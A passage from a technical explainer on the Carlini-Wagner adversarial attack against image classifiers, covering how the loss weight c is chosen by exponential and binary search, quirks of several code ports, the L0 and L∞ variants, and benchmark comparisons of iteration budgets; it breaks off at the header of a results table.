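The same reasoning works for a network that is not linear. Write g for the margin loss without its cut-off at −κ. Let δ* be the smallest perturbation that brings g to zero. At δ*, the distance term pulls back towards the original image with strength 2‖δ*‖. Just short of the boundary, the loss pushes the other way with strength c‖∇g‖, and just past it the push disappears. The perturbation δ* is a resting point if the push is at least as strong as the pull, so

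c* = 2‖δ*‖ / ‖∇g‖

with the gradient taken at δ*. This formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If some pixels of the solution are fully black or white, only the remaining pixels count in both lengths. The tanh substitution leaves the formula unchanged, because it multiplies both terms' gradients for a pixel by the same factor.

Optimisation theory calls a penalty with such a threshold exact. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, defines a penalty as exact if, for certain weights, a single minimisation can give the exact solution of the constrained problem. Its simplest example is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 1. Adding µ times the shortfall below 1 to x puts the minimum at x = 1 for every µ above 1, but if µ is below 1, the function keeps falling as x decreases.

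The chapter gives the threshold c* in terms of Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier is the rate at which the minimum value of the objective rises as a constraint tightens. In the linear example, the smallest squared length for a lead of m is m²/‖a‖², which rises at a rate of c* = 2m/‖a‖² as m grows. The attack reaches the full lead m only if c is at least c*.

The toy image from the first section shows how much the threshold c* can vary with the target. For the target "top", the distance is 0.2 and the gradient has length 4, so c* = 2 · 0.2/4 = 0.1. For the target "dark", both other classes tie with the target at the solution, so no single gradient describes the boundary there, and each class has its own multiplier, 0.15 for "top" and 0.35 for "bottom". Because the margin loss counts only the strongest competitor, the chapter's general formula adds the multipliers, which gives c* = 0.5. The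 perturbation that reaches "dark" is 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches "top", but its threshold is five times as large.

In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), Rottmann, Maag and colleagues proved a matching result for the L2 attack with κ = 0. They assumed a large enough c and a network built from ReLU units, which makes the logits piecewise linear. If a run converges and succeeds, it must end on the class boundary, because a small enough step can always bring an image inside the wrong class closer to the original. The proof uses projection and step lengths that shrink towards zero, not Adam with a fixed learning rate. It also guarantees only that the run ends somewhere on the boundary, not necessarily at the point nearest the original.

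Their paper also shows why an attacker cannot calculate c* directly. The formula requires δ*, which the attack is trying to find. Rottmann and colleagues replaced the unknown distance with the largest one possible, √d for an image of d numbers, and divided by the smallest gradient length near the boundary. For MNIST, √d is 28, about sixteen times Carlini and Wagner's average distance of 1.76 for random targets, so the resulting c would be far too high even if the gradient were known. Rottmann's team could calculate this c for a two-dimensional problem and a network with eight hidden neurons, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they used a binary search between 0 and 10¹⁰.

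### Why the loss has a corner and the distance a square

The margin loss has a threshold because its slope drops abruptly to zero at the boundary. The softplus loss still has half its full slope at the boundary, and the slope fades gradually beyond it, so raising c keeps increasing the lead. In the linear example, only c = 3 puts the result exactly on the boundary. A lower c doesn't reach it, and c = 100 more than doubles the perturbation.

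Squaring the margin would also remove the corner, but the run would always stop before the margin reached zero. The linear example would end at r = 6c/(1 + 4c), which is 1.2 for c = 1 and 1.496 for c = 100 but never reaches 1.5. The textbook chapter proves the general result that if a smooth penalty has its minimum where the constraint holds, its slope there is zero, so nothing balances the pull of the distance term.

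Carlini and Wagner justify their weighted sum by stating that some c > 0 gives it the same optimal solution as the original problem. This applies to both columns of the table with squared length, but the softplus loss requires one specific value of c, while the margin loss works with any value from the threshold upwards. In their comparison of losses, softplus perturbations were still at most 3% larger than margin-loss perturbations under the tanh substitution. They tried twenty values of c for each image, which is enough to come close to a single good value.

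Squaring the distance matters for a different reason. Without the square, the objective in the linear example has slope 1 − 2c at every r before the boundary, so the optimum is at zero when c is below 1/‖a‖ = 0.5 and at the boundary when c is above it. At exactly 0.5, every length in between is equally good. A run with c = 0.4 returns the original image, and the result doesn't show how close c was to 0.5.

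In a deep network, this all-or-nothing behaviour can leave a run stuck at the starting image. The gradient of plain length has norm 1 as soon as the image moves, so the image stays where it is if c‖∇g‖ is below 1 there, even if ‖∇g‖ is larger further away. The gradient of squared length is zero at the start and grows with distance, so any positive c moves the image if the loss has a nonzero gradient there. Plain length has the advantage that its threshold for c, 1/‖∇g‖, does not depend on the distance to the boundary.

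Carlini and Wagner's paper states the general problem with a plain norm but the L2 attack with a squared one. Its explanation of why probability-based losses need a huge c also relies on the plain norm, since it requires c to exceed the inverse of the gradient before the image moves at all. In January 2024, a user asked in the GitHub Issues for the paper's code why the L2 term is squared and what effect this has.

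### Why a large c still hurts

Setting c to a very large value instead of searching for it does not work well in practice, even if every c above the threshold has the same optimum. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with the margin loss and values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations grew as c rose.

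Since the exact optimum does not change, the larger distances must come from how gradient descent approaches it. Carlini and Wagner argue that a large c makes the early iterations greedy. Gradient descent moves the image in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, and the distance term has almost no effect, so the image can cross the boundary far from the nearest boundary point. With the smallest workable c, they argue, gradient descent reduces both terms together instead of reducing one first.

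The linear example cannot show this effect, because there the fastest direction is also the shortest way to the boundary, but it does show oscillation. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and c = 100, the first iteration increases the perturbation's length from 0 to 2, past the boundary at 1.5. The distance term then shortens the perturbation by 2% per iteration until its length falls to 1.48, and the next iteration increases it to 3.45. With c = 1.6, the image takes 138 iterations to cross the boundary, but the perturbation's length is then only 1.502. With c = 1.5, the image approaches the boundary but never reaches it, so in practice a successful c has to be slightly above the threshold.

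*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same behaviour for a classifier with two inputs, in a simulation without Adam. The attack could fail with a low weight, while with a higher one it could reach the best perturbation but kept crossing back and forth over the boundary. Oscillation on its own does little harm if the attack keeps the shortest successful perturbation it finds. In the run with c = 100, that perturbation has a length of 1.507, within 0.5% of the minimum.

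Adam removes the large jumps but adds a delay. With c = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient with respect to r is about −200 until the image reaches the boundary, after 150 iterations. Momentum then carries the image about 0.09 past it. There, only the distance term contributes a gradient, of about 3, but Adam still divides by a running average that reflects the earlier value of 200. The perturbation therefore shrinks by only about 0.0002 per iteration, and the image takes several hundred iterations to return to the boundary. With c = 2, the gradients on the two sides of the boundary are similar in size, so the image returns quickly.

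A run with a large c and a limited number of iterations may therefore end with a perturbation that is longer than necessary, even if it headed in the right direction. Carlini and Wagner's measurements are consistent with both this delay and greedy early iterations, and they do not show how much each contributes. The textbook chapter describes the general difficulty similarly, noting that too large a weight makes the penalised function hard to minimise and may require many iterations.

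### Is the smallest successful c the best one?

Carlini and Wagner tested their rule by comparing the smallest successful c with the c that gave the shortest perturbation. The smallest successful c gave a result within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. The best result is the best the same attack found with any c, so these figures do not measure the distance to the true minimum.

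The rule is good but not exact. In 2% of cases it gave a perturbation more than 30% longer than necessary, possibly because c* depends on the slope of the margin at the boundary as well as on the distance. Suppose a network has one boundary point at distance 1, with a margin gradient of length 0.5, and another at distance 1.5, with a margin gradient of length 1.5. Their thresholds are 4 and 2. For c = 3, a run can settle at the farther point but not at the nearer one, so a search for the smallest successful c may end with a perturbation 50% too long. This cannot happen if the margin falls linearly towards both boundaries, because the nearer one then has the steeper slope and the lower threshold.

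Setting c too low does much more harm than setting it too high, because the attack then finds no adversarial example at all, whereas a c that is too high usually just gives a somewhat larger perturbation than necessary. This may explain why Carlini, one of the attack's inventors, saw only a modest benefit from the search. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), he recalls that each of the attack's refinements, including twenty rounds of binary search, improved the results by something like 5%, and he now considers the attack too complicated. An average gain of 5% could still include much larger gains on individual images, which matter when the aim is to find each image's minimum distance.

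### Why each image and each model needs its own c

On MNIST, the best c varies by a factor of about 65,000 across images. In their 2018 paper on decoupling direction and norm, Rony and colleagues ran the attack with nine search steps per image, and the best values it found ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). These values don't measure c* directly, because the search tries only a few values and any c above the threshold may turn out best. But those limitations alone can't explain such a large spread.

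The formula for c* suggests where the spread comes from. In the linear case, c* is proportional to the initial lead m, so an image that the network barely classifies correctly needs almost no weight on the loss. c* is also inversely proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient ten times as long lowers c* by a factor of 100. A few images close to the boundary are enough to produce the very low values in the range, which is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the attack rarely succeeded below c = 0.1.

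Rony and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples during training, often require a higher c, partly because their decision boundaries are farther from the original images. On MNIST, the attack needed a mean L2 distance of 1.40 for the researchers' standard network and 2.52 for their adversarially trained one. If the gradients at the boundary were equally long, this difference would raise c* by a factor of 1.8. Any further increase would have to come from shorter gradients, meaning that the margin changes more slowly as the image changes.

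A fixed c that works on one model can therefore fail on another, and the failure would look like robustness. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a different attack that also balances misclassification against L2 size, with one weight shared across inputs. On the Adult dataset, raising that weight from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the L2 size from 0.45 to 0.85. Some of the increase in L2 size may come from harder inputs that succeed only at the higher weight. Even so, a shared weight cannot give each input the lowest value that works for it.

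### The scale of logits and pixels

The threshold also depends on units that have nothing to do with robustness. Multiplying all logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, divides c* by 100. In the linear example, c* falls from 1.5 to 0.015, while the boundary remains at 1.5. An attack with a fixed c could therefore behave very differently on a distilled network and its undistilled counterpart. (PGD has its own problems with logit scale, which depend on the loss it uses.)

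The pixel scale has an even stronger effect on the threshold. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance becomes 255 times as large and every gradient 255 times as small. The threshold therefore rises by a factor of 255², or about 65,000, which is coincidentally the same as the whole spread Rony and colleagues found between MNIST images. Carlini lists the pixel range and the choice between logits and probabilities among the details he and Wagner took care to specify because they were not yet standard. A value of c from one program is of little use in another unless these details are known.

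If a loss is wrong only by a positive factor, a search over a wide enough range compensates by finding a different c, and the measured distances stay essentially the same. Carlini acknowledges that two formulas in his and Wagner's list of candidate losses are wrong and says that a constant rescaling fixes them. But the faults visible in the printed formulas are a reversed sign and a wrong constant inside a logarithm. Changing c cannot correct the sign, because c is always positive, and it cannot correct the constant either. Carlini's remark therefore does not settle which functions the experiments used.

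Another way to deal with scale is to make the loss independent of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) divides the difference between the two competing logits by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. The attack also estimates the multiplier on this loss as it runs, raising it while the image is still correctly classified and lowering it once the label has changed, so it needs no separate search for c.

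## How does the search run, step by step?

The L2 attack cannot calculate the threshold c* in advance, so it tries different values of c to find it. It starts with a small c and multiplies it by 10 after each search step that fails. After the first success, c* should lie between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and each further step tries the value halfway between these two. Comments in *attack_cw.py*, an L∞ version built on the attack library Foolbox, label the two phases "exponential search" and "binary search".

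### The algorithm

Carlini and Wagner's paper calls the procedure a "modified binary search" without giving the exact rule, so the pseudocode below follows Carlini's program *l2_attack.py*. Here n is the number of search steps and c₀ is the starting value of c. Royal Bank of Canada's PyTorch translation, *carlini_wagner.py* (2018), updates c in the same way.

```
lower = 0,  upper = 10^10,  c = c₀,  best = none

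for each of the n search steps:
    set the perturbation to zero and clear Adam's averages
    if n ≥ 10 and this is the last search step:  c = upper
    success = no

    for each iteration, up to the limit:
        make one Adam update on  ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)
        if early abort is on, at every tenth of the limit:
            end this run unless the objective has fallen
            by at least 0.01% since the last check
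        if x + δ has the target label with a lead of κ:
            success = yes
            if ‖δ‖ is smaller than for best:  best = x + δ

    if success:  upper = min(upper, c)
    else:        lower = max(lower, c)

    if upper < 10^9:     c = (lower + upper) / 2
    else if no success:  c = 10 · c

return best
```

At every iteration, the program checks whether the current image is adversarial. The attack returns the adversarial image closest to the original, from any iteration of any search step. A later search step therefore cannot make the result worse, even with a poor c. The program also uses this check to decide how to change c. It counts a search step as a success if any iteration produces an adversarial image, even if the last one does not.

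Before each search step, the program returns to the original image and clears Adam's averages, so the result for one c does not depend on the values tried before it. *cw.py*, another PyTorch version, leaves out this reset. If a run with c = 5.5 ends just past the boundary, the next run starts there and counts as a success at its first iteration, whatever its c. The bisection can then keep lowering c below c*, where a run from the original image would fail.

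The program can also attack many images at once. It keeps a separate c, pair of bounds and best result for each image in a batch, so it may still be multiplying c by 10 for one image while bisecting for another.

### A trace for a threshold of 1.5

In the linear example from the previous section, a run succeeds if c is above 1.5. With c₀ = 0.001, nine search steps go as follows, if every run has enough iterations to converge:

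| Search step | c | Result | Largest failing c | Smallest successful c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails | 0.001 | none |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails | 0.01 | none |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails | 0.1 | none |
| 4 | 1 | fails | 1 | none |
| 5 | 10 | succeeds | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 5.5 | succeeds | 1 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 3.25 | succeeds | 1 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 2.125 | succeeds | 1 | 2.125 |
| 9 | 1.5625 | succeeds | 1 | 1.5625 |

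With four search steps, the search ends at c = 1 and reports failure, although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 1.5. With five, it finds one at c = 10, but this is almost seven times the threshold for success, and no steps remain to refine c. With nine, the smallest successful c is 4% above the threshold.

The first success leaves an interval from c/10 to c, with a width of 0.9c, and each further search step halves it. In the trace, four halvings reduce the width from 9 to 0.5625. Images with a high threshold get the least refinement because the first phase uses more of their search steps.

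The first phase changes c by factors of 10, but bisection then tries the ordinary average of the two bounds, which is slow when the threshold lies near the bottom of the interval. If the threshold is just above 1, four halvings of the interval from 1 to 10 reduce the smallest successful c only to 1.56. Using the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the bounds) would reduce it to 1.15 in the same number of runs.

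The result of each run also depends on the iteration limit. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the linear example crosses the boundary after 9 iterations for c = 10 but needs 160 for c = 1.5625. Under a limit of 100 iterations, the lowest c that succeeds is about 1.73, and the search would close in on that value because it treats a run that ends too early the same way as a run whose c is too low.

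### How far a short search reaches

The first search step uses c₀, and each failure multiplies c by 10. If nothing has succeeded before search step n, that step uses

c₀ · 10ⁿ⁻¹

which is the largest c that an unsuccessful search tries. To find anything, the search needs this value to exceed c*, so n must be greater than 1 + log₁₀(c*/c₀). For c* = 1.5 and c₀ = 0.001, that expression is 4.18, so the search needs five search steps.

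| Search steps | Largest c tried, c₀ = 0.001 | Largest c tried, c₀ = 0.01 | Largest c tried, c₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Rony and colleagues found best c values as high as 32 on MNIST. If an image needs a c of 32, a search starting at 0.001 takes six steps to find an adversarial example. A search limited to five steps stops at 10 and finds none.

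A short search can therefore make a network look robust when only the scale of its logits is unusual. Dividing all logits in the linear example by 100 raises the threshold from 1.5 to 150 but doesn't move the boundary. Starting from c = 0.001, a five-step search now fails, and a seven-step search succeeds at c = 1,000.

Programs handle this failure differently. Royal Bank of Canada's version returns the original image, which the network still classifies correctly, so it counts towards robust accuracy. Carlini's program returns a uniform mid-grey image, because it fills the result with zeros and zero is the middle of its pixel range, −0.5 to 0.5. A network may well give the grey image a different label, and an evaluation that checks only the label would then record a successful attack. If an evaluator drops the failures and averages the remaining distances, the average covers only the images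 with low thresholds.

An evaluator can detect this problem by checking the bounds on c. If a search ends without a success, c was still growing when it stopped, so the attack did not test larger values. The evaluator can repeat the attack with more search steps or a higher c₀ before treating the image as robust.

Starting too high is less harmful. With c₀ = 10, the attack on the linear example succeeds at the first search step. The lower bound is still zero, so the program halves c to 5 and then 2.5, fails at 1.25, and after nine search steps has a successful c of 1.523, closer to the threshold than in the trace above. But halving covers a wide range slowly. Nine search steps from 10 can go no lower than 0.039, whereas nine from 0.001 can multiply c by 10 eight times. For an image with a threshold of 0.0005, the search from 10 would end with a c almost eighty times too large, though it would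 still find an adversarial example.

Neither a higher nor a lower starting value c₀, therefore, always makes the attack stronger. Carlini (2016) claims in *nn robust attacks*, the page that accompanies the code, that every setting makes the attack strictly stronger in one direction and faster in the other. This is true of search steps and iterations, where more of either makes the attack stronger, but not of c₀. According to a more careful comment in the L2 program, the starting value does not matter if the number of search steps is large.

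### Ending a run early

Early abort, when turned on, keeps a run from using its remaining iterations after it has converged. The program checks the objective after every tenth of the iteration limit and ends the run if the objective has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check. In the linear example with c = 0.001, gradient descent can lower the objective only from 0.003 to 0.002999, a fall of 0.03%. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, that fall is enough for the run to continue past the check at iteration 1,000. The objective has not fallen further by iteration 2,000, so the run ends there and skips the remaining 8,000 iterations.

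Early abort ends only the current search step, and the search continues with the next c. Its check compares two single iterations, so a run that oscillates can fail it by chance while still finding closer adversarial examples.

Larger errors can arise in batches, because the program adds up the objectives of all images and checks only the sum. Suppose the attack has failed on one image for seven search steps, raising its c from 0.001 to 10,000, and the image's margin loss is stuck at 10. That image adds 100,000 to the sum. The run then continues only if the other images' objectives fall by a total of 10 within a tenth of the run, but a typical squared distance on MNIST is only about 3. The run may therefore stop while the other images are still improving.

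The first check causes a separate problem because it has no earlier objective to compare with. Royal Bank of Canada's version substitutes one million, so if the batch's sum starts above that, the run ends after one iteration and every image in the batch counts as a failure. The resistant image from the last paragraph reaches this threshold at its ninth search step, where c is 100,000 and the penalty is a million. For images that had already succeeded at a lower c, the false failure raises the lower bound to a value that might have worked, and any later search steps try only larger values.

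*carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests*, Ecosyste.ms' list of user reports and proposed changes for the original code, includes a proposal titled "Modified prev init value to avoid early breaking". Attacking one image at a time stops images from interfering with each other, but the substitute value still has an effect. Turning off early abort removes both problems but makes runs longer.

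### The repeated last search step

When the user asks for ten or more search steps, the program sets c to the upper bound in the last one. If an earlier step succeeded, this bound is the smallest c that has worked so far. The last step again starts from the original image with cleared averages, so it should reproduce the earlier result, apart from small numerical differences, and add almost nothing. It would be more useful with the random starting points that Carlini and Wagner describe in their paper.

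A note in *attack_cw.py* says of this rule that "it's not obvious why this is useful". According to *cw.py*, the rule ensures that the attack tries the largest c at least once, because a larger c makes success more likely. That explanation applies only if nothing has succeeded. In that case, the upper bound is still 10¹⁰, and the last search step jumps straight to it.

Because of this jump, the reach formula holds only for searches with at most nine steps. With ten steps starting from 0.001, the first nine reach 100,000 and the tenth uses 10¹⁰. At that weight, the distance term has practically no influence, so a success would show that the target label is reachable but would reveal little about the minimum distance. If early abort is on and the first comparison value is a million, a margin loss above 0.0001 pushes the objective past that value and ends the tenth run after its first iteration,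 so the jump has no practical effect.

### The L0 version: freezing pixels

The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it offers gradient descent no slope to follow. The L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool instead and removes pixels by elimination. Each round has three parts:

1. Run the L2 attack, but let it change only the pixels that are still free. At first, all of them are.
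2. For the adversarial example that it finds, estimate how much each pixel's change contributes to lowering the margin loss.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and start the next round.

The L0 attack stops when the L2 attack no longer succeeds with the free pixels, and it returns the last adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner note that the remaining set of pixels may not be the smallest possible. Once the attack fixes a pixel, it never frees it again, so a bad choice in an early round is permanent. The L2 attack can also fail because its run was too short, even though an adversarial example exists. The elimination then stops too early, and the L0 distance is too large.

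The paper estimates pixel i's contribution by multiplying its change δᵢ by gᵢ, the gradient of the margin loss with respect to that pixel, and freezes the pixel with the smallest product. Taken literally, this rule freezes the most useful pixel, because changes that lower the loss have negative products. The program by Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, uses absolute values, which gives the intended order.

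The program also differs from the paper's rule by taking the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, at a point where the margin loss is already almost zero. Because of its cut-off, the margin loss usually has zero gradient there, so the ranking depends mainly on how far each pixel has moved. Carlini and Wagner tested a rule that used only the size of the change and found that it led to L0 distances 1.5 times as large. The program may therefore produce a weaker attack than the one in the paper.

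The program freezes several pixels per round, because freezing one at a time would be slow for large images. The limit is about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, but the program stops sooner if it reaches a pixel with a large contribution. With all 784 pixels of an MNIST image changed, it can freeze nine per round. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, adapted the attack to speech recordings and found these limits too slow. His version can freeze up to half of the changed values at once.

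The attack saves time in two ways. First, each round starts from the previous adversarial example instead of the original image (a warm start). Freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little, so gradient descent starts close to the new solution. Second, the attack doubles c after each failure, without bisection, and carries the first value that works into the next round. In the linear example, doubling from 0.001 first succeeds at 2.048, on the twelfth attempt. In the paper, the search starts at 10⁻⁴ and stops above 10¹⁰, while in the program it starts at 0.001 and stops at two million.

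"Early abort" has a different meaning in this program. It ends a run at the first valid adversarial example, not when the objective stalls. The code accepts a success only when this option is on, so with it off, c keeps doubling until the program stops and returns nothing. Ecosyste.ms lists a user report of the same symptom in the L∞ program, titled "L_inf always fails if abort_early is False".

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, elimination worked far better than building up a set of pixels from nothing, as JSMA does. For random targets on MNIST, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, against 45 and 56 for two versions of JSMA. It also succeeded on every ImageNet photograph, changing an average of 410 pixels for random targets, or about 0.5% of the image. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because comparing all pairs of input values would have taken about 2³⁶ operations for each change.

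### The L∞ version: lowering a ceiling

The gradient of the L∞ norm is nonzero only for the largest coordinate of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly and got very poor results. To see why, suppose a perturbation has two coordinates, and in each iteration the margin loss pushes both up by 0.01 while the norm term pulls the larger one down by 0.03. The table compares this with a penalty that pulls every coordinate above a ceiling of 0.45 down by 0.03.

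| Iteration | Penalty on the L∞ norm | Penalty above 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.49) | (0.50, 0.49) |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.50) | (0.48, 0.47) |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.48) | (0.46, 0.45) |
| 3 | (0.47, 0.49) | (0.44, 0.46) |
| 4 | (0.48, 0.47) | (0.45, 0.44) |

Under the direct penalty, the two coordinates alternate as the largest. While the norm term lowers one, the margin loss raises the other, so the maximum falls by only 0.005 per iteration on average. With four coordinates of similar size, the norm term would lower each one only once every four iterations. In that time, each would rise by 0.04 and fall by 0.03, so the perturbation would grow. An image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which makes the imbalance far worse.

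The L∞ attack therefore uses the second kind of penalty, with a ceiling τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The penalty now shrinks all changes above the ceiling τ at once and with equal strength, and has no effect on those below it. The paper prints δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave darkened pixels unpenalised, but the ports of the attack include the absolute value. The ceiling starts at 1, the full range of a pixel. If a round finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. Otherwise it stops. Within a round, it finds c by doubling, as in the L0 version.

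The L∞ attack searches over τ, a ceiling on the size of the perturbation, whereas the L2 attack searches over c. τ only falls, so this isn't a binary search. After k reductions τ is 0.9ᵏ, so it takes 33 reductions to get from 1 to 8/255 (about 0.031), a common limit in robustness tests. Bisection between 0 and 1 would reach a similar precision in about nine rounds, but its first guesses would be far apart. With small reductions, each adversarial example nearly satisfies the next ceiling, so starting the next round from it (a warm start) works well. Carlini and Wagner report that the attack takes about as long as their L2 attack with a single starting point.

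The search makes at most 33 reductions. In the port by Villalba (2020), *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, τ first drops to the largest change in the adversarial example, if that is lower, and then shrinks by a tenth. If the largest change after the first round is 0.2, τ becomes 0.18 and the search skips more than a dozen reductions. The port stops once τ reaches 1/256, just under the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

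The success test has to check both the label and the ceiling τ. Villalba's port checks only the margin loss. Each round starts from an image that is already adversarial, so this test can pass at the first iteration, before the penalty has reduced the perturbation. The ceiling then keeps falling while the perturbation stays almost the same size, so an evaluator should measure the perturbation in the returned image rather than rely on the last value of τ.

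*attack_cw.py* combines the two kinds of search. Its outer loop searches over c as the L2 version does, multiplying by 10 and then bisecting, and its inner loop lowers τ as far as it can for each c. Unlike the doubling rule, the search over c can recover from a c that is too large. If τ falls for one c and then stalls, the program starts τ for the next c at the value where τ stalled, not at 1, so it does not repeat the whole descent.

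The L∞ version improved on earlier attacks less than the L0 and L2 versions did. For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found an average distance of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the iterative fast gradient sign method when its budget was also searched. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the older method did better, with 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, contradicting the paper's claim that its attacks found closer adversarial examples for every norm and dataset. Reducing τ by 10% at a time may explain part of this gap, because a search that stops at the first failure can miss an improvement of up to 10%.

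## How many search steps and iterations are enough, and how close does the attack get to the true minimum?

Carlini and Wagner gave their attack more computation than it usually needed. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or up to 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. In a footnote, they report that Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, and that they ran 10,000 for completeness. They do not define this optimum, but it can hardly be the true minimum distance, which they had no way to compute. The figure therefore shows how quickly a run settles, but not how close it gets to the true minimum.

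In later experiments with a total of 100 iterations, the attack found perturbations 12% to 25% larger than a long search did on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two to three times as large on ImageNet, even after tuning. Later experiments also tested networks small enough for the true minimum to be computed exactly. On these, the perturbations found by the L∞ and L1 versions averaged between 4% and 19% above the minimum. For the L2 version, there are only looser bounds on this gap.

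### Why extra search steps need extra iterations

The linear example from the earlier sections shows how the two settings depend on each other. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the perturbation has length c(1 − 0.98ᵏ) after k iterations, until it crosses the boundary at 1.5. The smallest c that succeeds within k iterations is therefore

c = 1.5 / (1 − 0.98ᵏ)

This gives a threshold for c of 3.78 with 25 iterations and 1.5005 with 400, against a true threshold of 1.5. With 25 iterations per step, the search converges to 3.78, and more search steps only locate that wrong value more precisely. Each time the gap between c and the true threshold halves, a run needs about 34 more iterations to cross the boundary.

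Finding c precisely has little value in itself. The search steps matter most for getting from the starting value c₀ to one that produces the first adversarial example. After that, the quality of the result depends mainly on how well gradient descent performs within each run.

Carlini and Wagner's 92% figure applies to single runs, and a whole search is more likely to include a slow run. If slow runs were spread at random, 53% of nine-step searches would contain at least one. A slow run can end as a false failure, which pushes c too high. However, slow runs probably cluster on difficult images, so most images would be unaffected and a few would be affected repeatedly.

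### Three budgets on three datasets

Rony and colleagues tested the untargeted L2 attack with three budgets: four search steps of 25 iterations each (4×25), one of 100 (1×100) and nine of up to 10,000 each (9×10,000). They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had the same architecture as Carlini and Wagner's, and the ImageNet network was Inception v3, which Carlini and Wagner had also attacked.

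The large budget used Carlini and Wagner's settings, with c₀ = 0.01 and early abort on. Those settings suit long runs, so for the two small budgets the researchers tried five learning rates and seven values of c on each dataset and kept the combination with the lowest median distance. They also ran DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest boundary. Finally, they ran their own attack, DDN, which sets the perturbation's length directly and needs no c.

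| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4×25 | 100% | 1.738 | 1.740 | 100 | 1.7 |
| | 1×100 | 99.4% | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 |
| | 9×10,000 | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 856.8 |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| | DDN, 300 | 100% | 1.436 | 1.439 | 300 | 4.5 |
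| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4×25 | 100% | 0.192 | 0.154 | 60 | 3.0 |
| | 1×100 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 |
| | 9×10,000 | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793.2 |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| | DDN, 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| | DDN, 300 | 100% | 0.149 | 0.132 | 300 | 14.2 |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
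| ImageNet | 4×25 | 100% | 1.581 | 1.338 | 63 | 379.3 |
| | 1×100 | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 | 287.1 |
| | 9×10,000 | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,755.6 |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| | DDN, 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 593.6 |
| | DDN, 300 | 100% | 0.375 | 0.321 | 300 | 1,779.4 |
| | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,933.6 |

The means cover only successful attacks. The medians cover all images and count each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image. Run times are for all 1,000 images on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

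On MNIST, going from one search step of 100 iterations to nine steps of 10,000 iterations each reduced the mean distance by 12% and raised the run time from under two seconds to 14 minutes. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell by 11% and the run time rose from five seconds to half an hour. On ImageNet, the longer search halved the distance but took 35 hours instead of five minutes.

These experiments tested nothing between 100 iterations and tens of thousands, so they do not show at what point more iterations bring little improvement. Given Carlini and Wagner's footnote, nine search steps of 1,000 iterations each would be a natural setting to try. At the speeds in the table, that search would take about two and a half minutes on MNIST, seven and a half minutes on CIFAR-10 and 15 hours on ImageNet.

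### With 100 iterations, success costs distance

The two small budgets fail in different ways, which is easiest to see in targeted attacks. Rony and colleagues attacked every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 randomly chosen classes per image on ImageNet. The "hardest target" columns below take, for each image, the class on which the attack did worst. (The original tables call this the least likely class.)

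| Dataset | Attack | Success, all targets | Mean L2 | Success, hardest target | Mean L2 |
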